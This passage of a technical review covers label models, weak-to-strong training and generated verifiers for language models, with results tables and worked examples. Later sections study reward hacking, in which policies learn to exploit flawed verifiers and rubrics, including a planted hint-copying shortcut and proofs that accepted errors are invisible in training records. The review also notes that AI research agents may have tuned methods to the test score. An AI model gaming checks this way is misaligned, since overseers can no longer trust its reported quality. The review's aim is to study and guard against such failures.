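If a strong model already understands a task, it might be able to label the data without any teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for this at Anthropic, called Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For a set of labels D, the score is

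score(D) = w × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each example's label given all the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a maths problem as correct. Without this penalty, giving every example the same label could score highly, which is the same useless solution that Collins and Singer ran into.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

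The table shows the percentage accuracy of models trained on labels from three sources. The reference labels are trusted, except in the third row, where they come from single human annotators.

| Task | Labels from the search | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
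| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The last task comes closest to being one people can't label, since human annotators were right only 60 percent of the time. Its trusted labels came from what the bloggers said about themselves.

The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to know this preference, and the method did no better than chance. A single trusted label might not identify the preference either, but a word-based heuristic fitted to a modest seed set could find it easily.

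### When something else stands out more than the truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting true-or-false judgements from Llama models when the data are less convenient. Some methods prompted the model with its own earlier labels. Others trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, either on an easy labelled task or without labels. One of the methods without labels, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores.

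One test paired a right maths solution with a wrong one and added a note to the prompt in which a character agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, probably because these features stand out less to the model. On political statements, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts.

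Unbalanced training data also caused problems. The methods had to identify malicious computer commands after training on data that were 99 or 100 percent safe. One probe was instead trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers. With the larger Llama model, its AUC was 0.87 and no other method exceeded 0.75, but with the smaller model its AUC was only 0.67.

The methods were also bad at abstaining. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no agreed true or false answer, the methods scored both with similar confidence. Combining several probes, or adding the easy labelled task to the unsupervised training, helped in some tests but not reliably.

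Even in these results, the unsupervised probes had some help from the true labels. Training a probe without labels doesn't establish which end of its direction means "true", just as a label model can't distinguish between accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1. Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored better against the true labels. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and they replaced the coherence search with a substitute that needs less compute, so their results don't directly show how those methods would perform.

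### An automated search for better methods

The highest PGR in these experiments came from AI agents in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve how a 4-billion-parameter model learns from a half-billion-parameter one. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

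Several of the agents' methods resemble the ones in this history. One selected the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's embeddings, and reached 0.75. Another, like a label model, estimated how the supervisor's error rate varied from example to example and combined that with the student's initial prediction to get a probabilistic label. It repeated the process after training and reached 0.78.

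However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they may have tuned their methods to the test. Computing PGR also requires true labels, which nobody would have for a superhuman task. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another method the researchers transferred failed on code. On a production-scale Claude model, the label-model method gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

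### Pointing to a concept or copying a supervisor

These results may mean that the strong model already has the right concept and the weak labels only point to it. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) takes this view, describing weak supervision as drawing out knowledge that the supervisor lacks. The results of the coherence search fit this view well, as does the finding that a probe trained on comparisons of numbers could spot malicious commands.

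Burns and colleagues found more direct support in a set of language tasks. A linear probe trained on true labels was right 72 percent of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78 percent, close to the 82 percent from fine-tuning the model on true labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels apparently made the correct concept easier to read from the model's activations. Larger student models also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

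Alternatively, the student may learn to predict its supervisor, including the supervisor's systematic mistakes. In the same experiments, students often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they were copying some errors. On the language tasks, stopping each run when its true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end. Students often moved towards the right concept early in training and began to fit the supervisor's mistakes later.

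Whether the student copies its supervisor's errors or outperforms it seems to depend on how easily the student can learn those errors. Burns and colleagues compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. If the mistakes were random, the student could learn to ignore them and do much better than its supervisor. If the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student improved very little. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt. Average PGR fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent, and with the confidence method it fell from about 80 percent to 5 percent.

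This is a concern for generated heuristics, whose mistakes are often very easy to learn. A threshold on area or a short list of keywords is simpler than the judgements of even a small language model. A large model with all its weights trainable could probably learn the two-word rule perfectly, which the linear classifier in the review experiment could not. Something else would then have to make the model predict the correct labels instead of the rule's.

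The two readings predict different answers only where the supervisor is wrong, and nobody knows which cases those are on a task that humans cannot label.

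## From labels to rewards: generated checks on a model's own outputs, 2024 to 2026

The heuristics described so far sort existing examples, such as tumours or film reviews, into classes. The same methods can label a language model's outputs. Each example is then a request and the model's output, and the label is +1 if the output is good and −1 if it isn't. A program or model that assigns these labels is called a verifier, and a weak verifier is one that is often wrong. Developers can use the labels to choose among several outputs, to tell the model what to fix, or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

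### Preference labels from length and keywords

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses, each labelled with the one people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simple heuristics could supply some of these labels. Some rules vote for the response that is longer, contains more numbers, is harder to read, repeats more of its words, or has a more positive tone. These rules abstain when the two responses tie, or when their values fall outside a range in which the rule seemed to work. Other rules count keywords and text patterns, and GPT-4 suggested the patterns. Snorkel's label model merges the votes.

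For three datasets, Hauptvogel and colleagues kept between 1 and 10 percent of the labels and replaced the rest with labels from the heuristics. For the fourth, MT-Bench, they kept all the training labels and added about 24,200 new pairs of responses from two small language models. The table compares reward models trained with and without the heuristics' labels.

| Dataset | Size | Label model's accuracy | Trusted labels | F1 with these alone | Best F1 with heuristics' labels added |
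| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers' preferences) | 169,000 pairs | 53% | 14,472 | 59.5 | no gain |
| HH-RLHF | same | 53% | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4's preferences) | 64,000 prompts | 57% | 4,828 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 64,000 prompts | 64% | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| MT-Bench (mostly graduate students' preferences) | 3,300 pairs | 68% | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

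The gains are probably overstated, because each comes from the best of several runs that used different numbers of added labels and were compared on the evaluation set. With 2,419 trusted labels from UltraFeedback, adding the 1,890 most confident heuristic labels raised F1 from 61 to 63, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59. The largest gain was on MT-Bench, whose evaluation set had only 386 examples.

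The method failed on HH-RLHF because its labels were only 53 percent accurate. As a rule of thumb, if labels are right with probability α and their errors are random, it takes about 1/(2α − 1)² of them to replace one trusted label. At 53 percent accuracy, it takes about 280, so all 130,000 heuristic labels would be worth fewer than 500 trusted ones. The real errors are also not random. For a question about when Nebraska joined the union, the label model rated the response "What year?" above "1867".

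Hauptvogel and colleagues also rejected some rules that fitted their data. In the rescored UltraFeedback sample, the preferred responses contained 317 harmful words and the others 238, but they didn't expect a preference for harmful words to carry over to new data. A generator that selects rules only by their performance on labelled examples would have no basis for excluding this one.

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs that each score a response for a quality such as logical coherence. Each program votes for the higher-scoring of two responses and abstains if the difference is too small. The system uses 500 labelled pairs per dataset to set the abstention thresholds, select fewer than 20 programs and fit a label model.

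Across five datasets, the merged votes matched the trusted preference 78 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for GPT-5. The programs ran about 47 times faster than a language model of similar accuracy. A reward model trained on the programs' labels scored higher on RewardBench, a test of reward models, than one trained on a commercial model's labels, and the API cost was about a fiftieth as much.

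### Weaver: merging existing verifiers

A language model that answers a question 100 times will often be right at least once, but someone still has to find the right answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system first presented in 2025 that does this by combining evaluations from 33 existing models. Some are reward models, which score answers, and others are language models prompted to judge whether an answer is correct.

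1. Weaver rescales each reward model's scores to lie between 0 and 1, then turns them into yes-or-no votes. It sets the threshold using correct answers to about 1 percent of the questions, which is five to ten questions per dataset.
2. It discards verifiers with lopsided votes. If between 20 and 80 percent of the answers are right, it keeps only verifiers that approve between 20 and 80 percent of them.
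3. It estimates how often each remaining verifier approves right answers and how often it approves wrong ones.
4. It merges the votes and picks the answer with the highest probability of being right.

No verifier abstains, so coverage is always 100 percent. Step 3 uses two rates per verifier because many verifiers approve too easily, and a single accuracy figure would hide this. Let π be the share of answers that are right, tᵢ the share of right answers that verifier i approves (its true-positive rate), and fᵢ the share of wrong answers that it approves (its false-positive rate). If the verifiers err independently among right answers and among wrong ones, then

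P(i approves) = πtᵢ + (1 − π)fᵢ

P(i and j both approve) = πtᵢtⱼ + (1 − π)fᵢfⱼ

Subtracting P(i approves) × P(j approves) from the second line leaves

π(1 − π)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ)

Like the agreement formula in data programming, this is a product of one term per verifier, so three verifiers are enough to solve for each tᵢ − fᵢ, apart from the sign. With 33 verifiers there are far more equations than unknowns, so Weaver searches for the rates that come closest to satisfying all of them.

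The labelled questions are also used to estimate π, and an estimate from only a handful of them can be far off. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the answering model was nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others, so an estimate of π from six questions would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. An error of that size has a fairly small effect on the estimated rates. For a verifier with a t of 0.90 and an f of 0.50, taking π to be 0.55 when it is 0.40 gives estimates of 0.84 and 0.44, each 0.06 too low.

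The table shows how often each method selected a right answer from 100 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, in percent.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Most common answer | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 49.7 | 72.7 |
| Plain average of ten top reward models | 41.3 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| Perfect verifier | 81.0 | 91.9 |

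A simpler method fits the verifiers' weights directly to the labelled questions. This works well with labels for every question, but accuracy falls by 20.1 percent on average with only 1 percent of the labels. On the three datasets with published figures, logistic regression fitted to 1 percent of the labels selected the right answer 56 to 72 percent of the time, 16 to 23 percentage points below Weaver. Direct training usually beat generated heuristics when both had the same 100 labels, but a few questions are not enough to fit 33 weights. Weaver gets most of its information about the verifiers from the unlabelled answers.

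Weaver did depend on labels in other ways. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had already excluded reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets. In one ablation, average accuracy was 84.5 percent with 1 percent of the questions labelled and 87.5 percent with 5 percent. In another, discarding lopsided verifiers raised average accuracy from 79.4 to 85.2 percent, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 52.0 to 72.7 percent.

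Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter end model on Weaver's merged probabilities. The end model kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy and used 0.03 percent of the compute for verification.

### Programs that check a room layout

*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest modern counterpart to Snuba. A user describes a room or a poster, for example a practice room with a piano in one corner and a semicircle of chairs for a string quartet. A generator produces 100 layouts, and the user labels about ten of them as good or bad, with optional notes such as "the piano is not in the corner".

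GPT-5.4 then writes 50 programs that check whether a layout matches the description. It builds them from a set of simple spatial tests, such as whether two objects intersect or whether a chair faces a table. These tests serve the same purpose as Snuba's primitives. To make the programs differ, the model writes a separate plan for each one before writing the code.

Each program returns True, False or Abstain. Snuba's heuristics abstain when their confidence is low, but the prompt for GPT-5.4 limits Abstain to cases where the layout data lack the information needed to decide. A program that has this information must return True or False, even if it is likely to be wrong.

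The next step filters the programs on the labelled layouts. A program survives if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- its F1 is at least 0.5
- at least 75 percent of the layouts it accepts are good
- at least 75 percent of the layouts it rejects are bad

A version of Weaver that allows abstentions then merges the votes of the remaining programs. Zhang and colleagues report that Weaver failed in this setting when it used only its own filter, which removes programs that give nearly every layout the same verdict. Bad layouts outnumbered good ones on 23 of the 26 tasks, so the labelled sets contained few good examples, and programs written from them tended to reject good layouts too. The filter misses such a program if it still accepts enough layouts overall. But Weaver's label model assumes that every program does better than chance, and it is especially poor at handling false rejections.

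The stronger filter has weaknesses too. If 80 percent of the layouts are bad, about 80 percent of the rejections made by a program that rejects at random will be correct, so it will usually meet the third condition. As in Snuba, the same labelled layouts are also used to both write and score the programs. GPT-5.4 sees them and is told to match their labels when it writes the programs, and the filter then scores the programs on those layouts. Even if the labels were fresh, ten would be far too few for a guarantee like Snuba's, because with 50 programs and a 5 percent chance that the guarantee fails, the margin of error would be 0.62.

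The programs did much better than language models that judged the layouts directly. The table shows average F1 over 13 room tasks and 13 poster tasks.

| Verifiers | Rooms, merged by Weaver | Rooms, majority vote | Posters, merged by Weaver | Posters, majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Language models reading the layout data | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
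| Language models looking at a picture | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to seven times comes from comparing the two kinds of verifier under the merging method that worked worst for the language models. At their best, the programs scored 0.84 on rooms and 0.79 on posters, while the language models scored 0.49 and 0.59. Three of the four judging models were small open ones, so a group of stronger models might narrow the gap.

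Weaver's largest advantage over a majority vote came on tasks where most programs were too strict. For the cover of a book about architecture, the majority vote accepted 3 percent of the good designs, while Weaver accepted 94 percent, because it had learned from the votes which programs rejected too many designs. Weaver did worse on five tasks that used an existing collection of rooms, where its average F1 was 0.64 and its lowest was 0.24.

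### Choosing, retrying and training

A flawed check does more damage when a model optimises harder against it. Choosing among finished outputs is the weakest form of this optimisation, because the choice is limited to what the model already produces. If one output in 1,000 is bad but gets a perfect score, a batch of 100 will contain such an output about 10 percent of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 63 percent.

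Feedback for a retry applies more pressure, because the model can tailor its next attempt to that feedback. Zhang and colleagues tested this by returning rejected layouts to the generator for up to ten attempts. In one version, the generator was told only that the layout had failed. In another, it also received messages from the programs that had voted False, such as which chair faced the wrong way, with messages from the most reliable programs first. A person then judged 25 final layouts for each of five room tasks.

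| Feedback | Layouts the person accepted | Average attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.4% | 1 |
| From GPT-5.4 looking at a picture | 40.8% | 2.9 |
| Pass or fail from the programs | 65.6% | 6.4 |
| Detailed messages from the programs | 89.6% | 2.2 |

The paper calls the last result a 66.2 percent improvement, but the acceptance rate nearly quadrupled, so the gain is 66.2 percentage points. Retrying against a poor verifier can be useless. On the string quartet task, the person accepted 12 percent of the layouts made with GPT-5.4's feedback and 14 percent of those made without feedback, because GPT-5.4 accepted many layouts that the person rejected.

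Updating the model's weights applies the most pressure, because the changes accumulate. If each round of training doubles the odds of the one-in-1,000 output, it will make up about half of all outputs after ten rounds. A check that is accurate on the model's original outputs may therefore still be unsafe to train on. Models do learn to exploit flawed checks during training.

One way to test a check is to train on it and look at the result. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes Eureka, a system that does this. A language model writes several reward functions in Python, and Eureka trains a separate policy (the model that controls the robot) on each. It ranks the functions by how well their policies do on the true measure of the task, then has the language model revise the best one. The final rewards beat human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark,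 but the method works only where a true measure of success exists.

### Generated checklists as rewards

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on checks that another model had written. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", the checklist has three items. During training, a separate language model judged whether the response met each item, and the reward depended on the share it met.

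Training on generated checklists, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval from 73.9 to 85.0 percent. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions whose requirements a program can check exactly. Training on exact programmatic checks instead raised the score to 88.9 percent, so the generated checklists achieved about three quarters of that gain without using those checks.

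Both the checklist and the judge mattered. The next table gives IFEval scores after a shorter period of training.

| Who wrote the checklist | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| Nobody: true requirements from the dataset | 85.9 | 86.6 |

When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model acted as the judge, with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, the score did not improve at all.

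A checklist can help even if the judge is poor, because averaging several verdicts reduces noise. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole responses, it approved 48 percent of the correct ones and 34 percent of the incorrect ones. When it judged single requirements, it approved 87 percent of those that the response met and 28 percent of those it didn't.

Suppose a prompt has four requirements and the reward is the share of them that a judge approves. A response that meets all four gets an average reward of 0.87, and one that meets three gets 0.73. This gap of about 0.15 is hardly larger than the 0.14 gap from judging whole responses. But if the judge's errors on the four requirements are independent, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.18, compared with about 0.5 for a single verdict. It therefore takes far fewer samples to detect that the complete response is better.

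The drawback of a checklist is that a response missing a requirement still gets most of the reward. Dash and colleagues prove that a checklist gives a more accurate training signal than a single verdict if the bias from this partial credit is small enough. Their proof also assumes that the judge's errors are independent across items, and adding items can't correct for a judge that systematically approves incomplete responses.

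### Turning an abstention into a reward

When heuristics label an archive, an example on which they all abstain can be left out of the training set. In reinforcement learning, the model has already produced the output, and the developer has to decide what reward to give it if the heuristics abstain. A reward of zero is usually not neutral, because many systems, including the one by Dash and colleagues, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for one prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

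Suppose an output gets +1 if a check accepts it, −1 if the check rejects it and 0 if the check abstains. If the check accepts four of eight outputs, rejects two and abstains on two, the average reward is 0.25, so training discourages the two outputs it abstained on because they scored below average. If it accepts one, rejects five and abstains on two, the average is −0.5, so training encourages the two it abstained on. On hard prompts, where the check rejects most outputs, the model would then learn to produce outputs that the check can't judge.

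One solution is to pass undecided cases to another judge. *Codifying the Judge* does this when its programs all abstain or disagree too much. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) decides whether to do this before there is any output to judge. Its prompt tells a language model to write a checking program only if the program can test the requirement exactly, and otherwise to return "NONE" and leave the requirement to another judge. In practice, this limits the programs to checking format and syntax.

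In one version of Dash and colleagues' system, the model being trained also acts as the judge, voting up to eight times on each checklist item. The reward counts an item as met only if at least six of eight votes approve it, so an uncertain verdict counts as a failure. The system also uses the verdicts as labels to train the model's judgement, but it leaves out items with four or five approvals. This caution is meant to prevent false approvals. When the model judged itself without such safeguards, its IFEval score fell to 55.1 percent.

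Some checks can only show that an output is wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a few public tests for a program. Failing one is strong evidence of a mistake, but a program can pass them all and still be wrong. In the terms used for heuristics, such a check votes −1 or abstains, and a reward of +1 for passing counts every abstention as a positive vote. If 30 percent of programs are correct and the tests catch 60 percent of the incorrect ones, only 52 percent of those that pass are correct. The paper's method relies on the failures, which are much more trustworthy.

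Experiments on models' refusals to answer show how strongly a fixed middle reward can shape behaviour, although a model's refusal is different from a check's abstention. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70 percent of the time, so answering had a positive expected reward if λ was below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. With λ at a quarter of this value, the trained model declined at most 3 percent of the problems. With λ at four times this value, it declined at least 99 percent, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

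A label model can provide a more principled value for abstentions. Suppose the reward is the probability that an output is good, estimated by combining the heuristics' votes. If abstentions carry no information about quality, an output on which every heuristic abstains should get the base rate, the share of outputs that are good. That is roughly the average reward, so GRPO would neither encourage nor discourage the output. But the base rate differs between prompts and changes during training. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and these outputs still get 0.2, GRPO will discourage them.

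## When the model being trained produces the data, 2020 to 2026

When a model trains on its own outputs, the base rate changes, and so can the accuracy of the heuristics. Training makes some kinds of output common and others rare, so heuristics that were accurate on last week's outputs may be wrong about most of this week's.

### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models that change the data they have to predict. Their main example is a bank that estimates loan applicants' risk of default and charges high-risk applicants more interest. The higher payments make those applicants more likely to default.

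Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ)

The usual response to changing data is to repeatedly retrain on the newest data. If this process converges, the resulting model is performatively stable, meaning no other model does better on the data this one produces. But another model might produce different data and do better on that data than the stable model does on its own.

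Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose a visible feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)x. The stable model has θ = 0.25. When x is +1, it predicts heads with 75 percent probability, and heads comes up 75 percent of the time. The model with the lowest squared error has θ = 0.33. When x is +1, it predicts 83 percent and heads comes up 77 percent of the time, but its average error is lower because the more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable.

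*Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that retraining converges to a stable model, one that retraining on the data it produces leaves unchanged, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl everywhere) and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, every stable model is close to the best one. Without such conditions, stable models can be arbitrarily poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples, including one where retraining converges to the highest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it produces. A later review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes methods that slow retraining down to prevent large changes between rounds, but these methods also aim for stability.

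Unlike the bank, which at least finds out who defaulted, a policy trained on heuristics' labels gets no feedback on which of its outputs were good. Training can therefore converge on outputs that every heuristic accepts but that are all bad.

### Archives, filtered archives and a model's own outputs

How much the data can change during training depends on where they come from. A fixed archive doesn't change, so if the hospital chose its seed images at random from the archive, they remain a fair sample of it however long training lasts.

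Sometimes the model's outputs determine which archived examples it trains on. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that can keep or drop questions according to the model's uncertainty about them. Filtering changes the mix of examples, but only within limits. If a type of tumour makes up 5 percent of the archive and the filter keeps a quarter of all images, that type can make up at most 20 percent of what is left.

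There is no such limit when the data are the model's own outputs, because the effects of successive rounds of training build up. Training can also produce outputs that the original model would almost never have written, and a seed set from before training won't contain any of those.

### A shift that Snuba's test misses

An invented example shows how this can make Snuba's stopping rule fail. Three heuristics label a language model's outputs as good or bad, and the outputs fall into two regions. Each heuristic is right 90 percent of the time in region A and 10 percent of the time in region B, which might contain long answers full of plausible padding. The example assumes that the heuristics never abstain and that, within each region, good and bad outputs are equally common and the heuristics' errors are independent.

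Any two heuristics agree on 82 percent of outputs in region A, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. By the same calculation, they agree on 82 percent in region B, where both are usually wrong. A label model that assumes its heuristics are more accurate than chance will therefore estimate their accuracy at 0.90 for any mixture of the two regions.

At first, 5 percent of outputs are in region B. The true accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, which is also the expected accuracy on a random seed set. With three heuristics, 100 seed examples, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, the formula from Proposition 1 gives a tolerance ε of about 0.045. The gap between 0.90 and 0.86 is 0.04, so the heuristics pass. Then training moves 60 percent of the outputs into region B, but the seed set stays the same.

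| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of outputs in region B | 5% | 60% |
| Agreement between each pair | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Label model's estimate α̃ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected accuracy on the old seed set α̂ | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gap that the test checks | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| True accuracy α* | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Merged labels that are right | 92% | 41% |

Under the proposition, α̃ should be within 0.2 of the true accuracy, but it is now off by 0.48. Accuracy on a real seed set of 100 would vary by a few points, so luck would partly determine whether the heuristics passed at the start. But neither number in the test depends on how many outputs are in region B, so the test would give the same result before and after the shift.

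The reward itself can cause the same failure that a change of hospital can cause by accident. Each heuristic approves 90 percent of the good outputs in region A and 90 percent of the bad outputs in region B. If bad outputs in region B are easier to produce, training will favour them. The classes would then no longer be balanced, and the approval rate would rise. It also rises when training succeeds, so the rise alone would not reveal the failure.

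### When accepted errors grow

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed this problem for a single verifier that stays fixed during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier is a program that checks each response, and the policy gets a reward if the response passes. They assumed that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so its only mistakes are accepting incorrect ones, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

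Let p be the share of responses the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Responses that are both accepted and correct make up p(1 − q) of the total. Training raises p but doesn't control q, so this share can fall even as the verifier accepts more responses. If p rises from 50 to 80 percent while q rises from 10 to 50 percent, it falls from 45 to 40 percent.

Proposition 3.2 gives the exact condition for q to grow. Let g be the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make correct responses more likely as fast as possible (strictly, the gradient of the log of their total probability). Let h be the same for accepted errors and n for rejected responses. Under idealised training in infinitely small steps, q grows if and only if

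(h − g) · (g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. Accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to how common they are, so the more of them a policy already makes, the more strongly training favours them.

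In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one response of each kind, each with its own parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so errors grow relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. In a language model, responses share parameters, and errors can start to grow from a much smaller fraction.

In their simulations with shared features, correctness rose along with the reward when 10 percent of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout the recorded period.

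They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying it earned the reward. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers had planted this shortcut and had first trained the model to use it some of the time, so the result doesn't measure how common such failures are.

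### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't always detect accepted errors from the record of the training run, even if the record contains every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient.

The responses that the verifier accepts could all be correct, or some could be wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the policy gets the same rewards and the record has the same distribution. An alarm based on the record will therefore go off equally often in both cases (Proposition 4.1).

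Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong isn't enough to identify which ones. By Proposition 4.2, whatever method is used to label accepted responses from the record, for each response there is a possible truth under which the method mislabels it at least half the time. By Proposition 4.3, if two worlds swap the roles of correct responses and accepted errors, any change to training that suppresses errors in one suppresses correct responses in the other. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer errors without the risk of also suppressing correct responses.

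A monitor of a training run needs an outside assumption, just as a label model does to choose between accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1. The proofs are consistent with any assignment of right and wrong to the accepted responses. A person or another model reading the responses may spot many errors in practice, but they do so using their knowledge of the subject, which nothing in the record can confirm.

The propositions don't apply directly to an old seed set because, unlike the record, it has labels showing which outputs were actually good. In the two-region example, about five of the 100 seed outputs would come from region B. The heuristics' errors there would not be visible in the average over the whole seed set, but someone who already suspected a problem with long answers could check those five separately and find that each heuristic was wrong about nearly all of them.

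Rarer regions may not appear in the seed set at all. Labelling the current model's outputs would be far more useful than labelling more of the original model's, which would help only slowly. Moya and colleagues audit current outputs in this way and use the results to correct the training.

### Rubrics in medicine and science

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how a verifier's errors change as a policy trains against it. Each medical or scientific question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. The verifier, either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, judged each criterion, and the policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the weighted score. For comparison, a panel of three stronger models judged the same answers.

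Every 25 steps, they calculated the weighted share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This measures only what training has just taught the policy.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
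| New credits that were wrong, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of the gain | still rising at the end, 0.316 |

Agreement of 83 percent on the untrained model's answers was little indication that most new medical credits would be wrong by the end. With the strong verifier, the policy's reward stayed close to the panel's throughout, probably because this verifier made fewer mistakes that were easy to exploit, so the policy could usually gain reward more easily by meeting the criteria.

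Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the cases where credit was wrongly given, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35 percent, the verifier counted something the answer had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted something that was only on a related topic. These proportions hardly changed during training.

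The strong verifier did not make up for what the rubrics left out. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers 86 percent of the time when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers 78 percent of the time when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and only 9 percent was on things to avoid or on checking that claims were true. In the terms used for heuristics, nearly every criterion abstained on whether an answer was too long.

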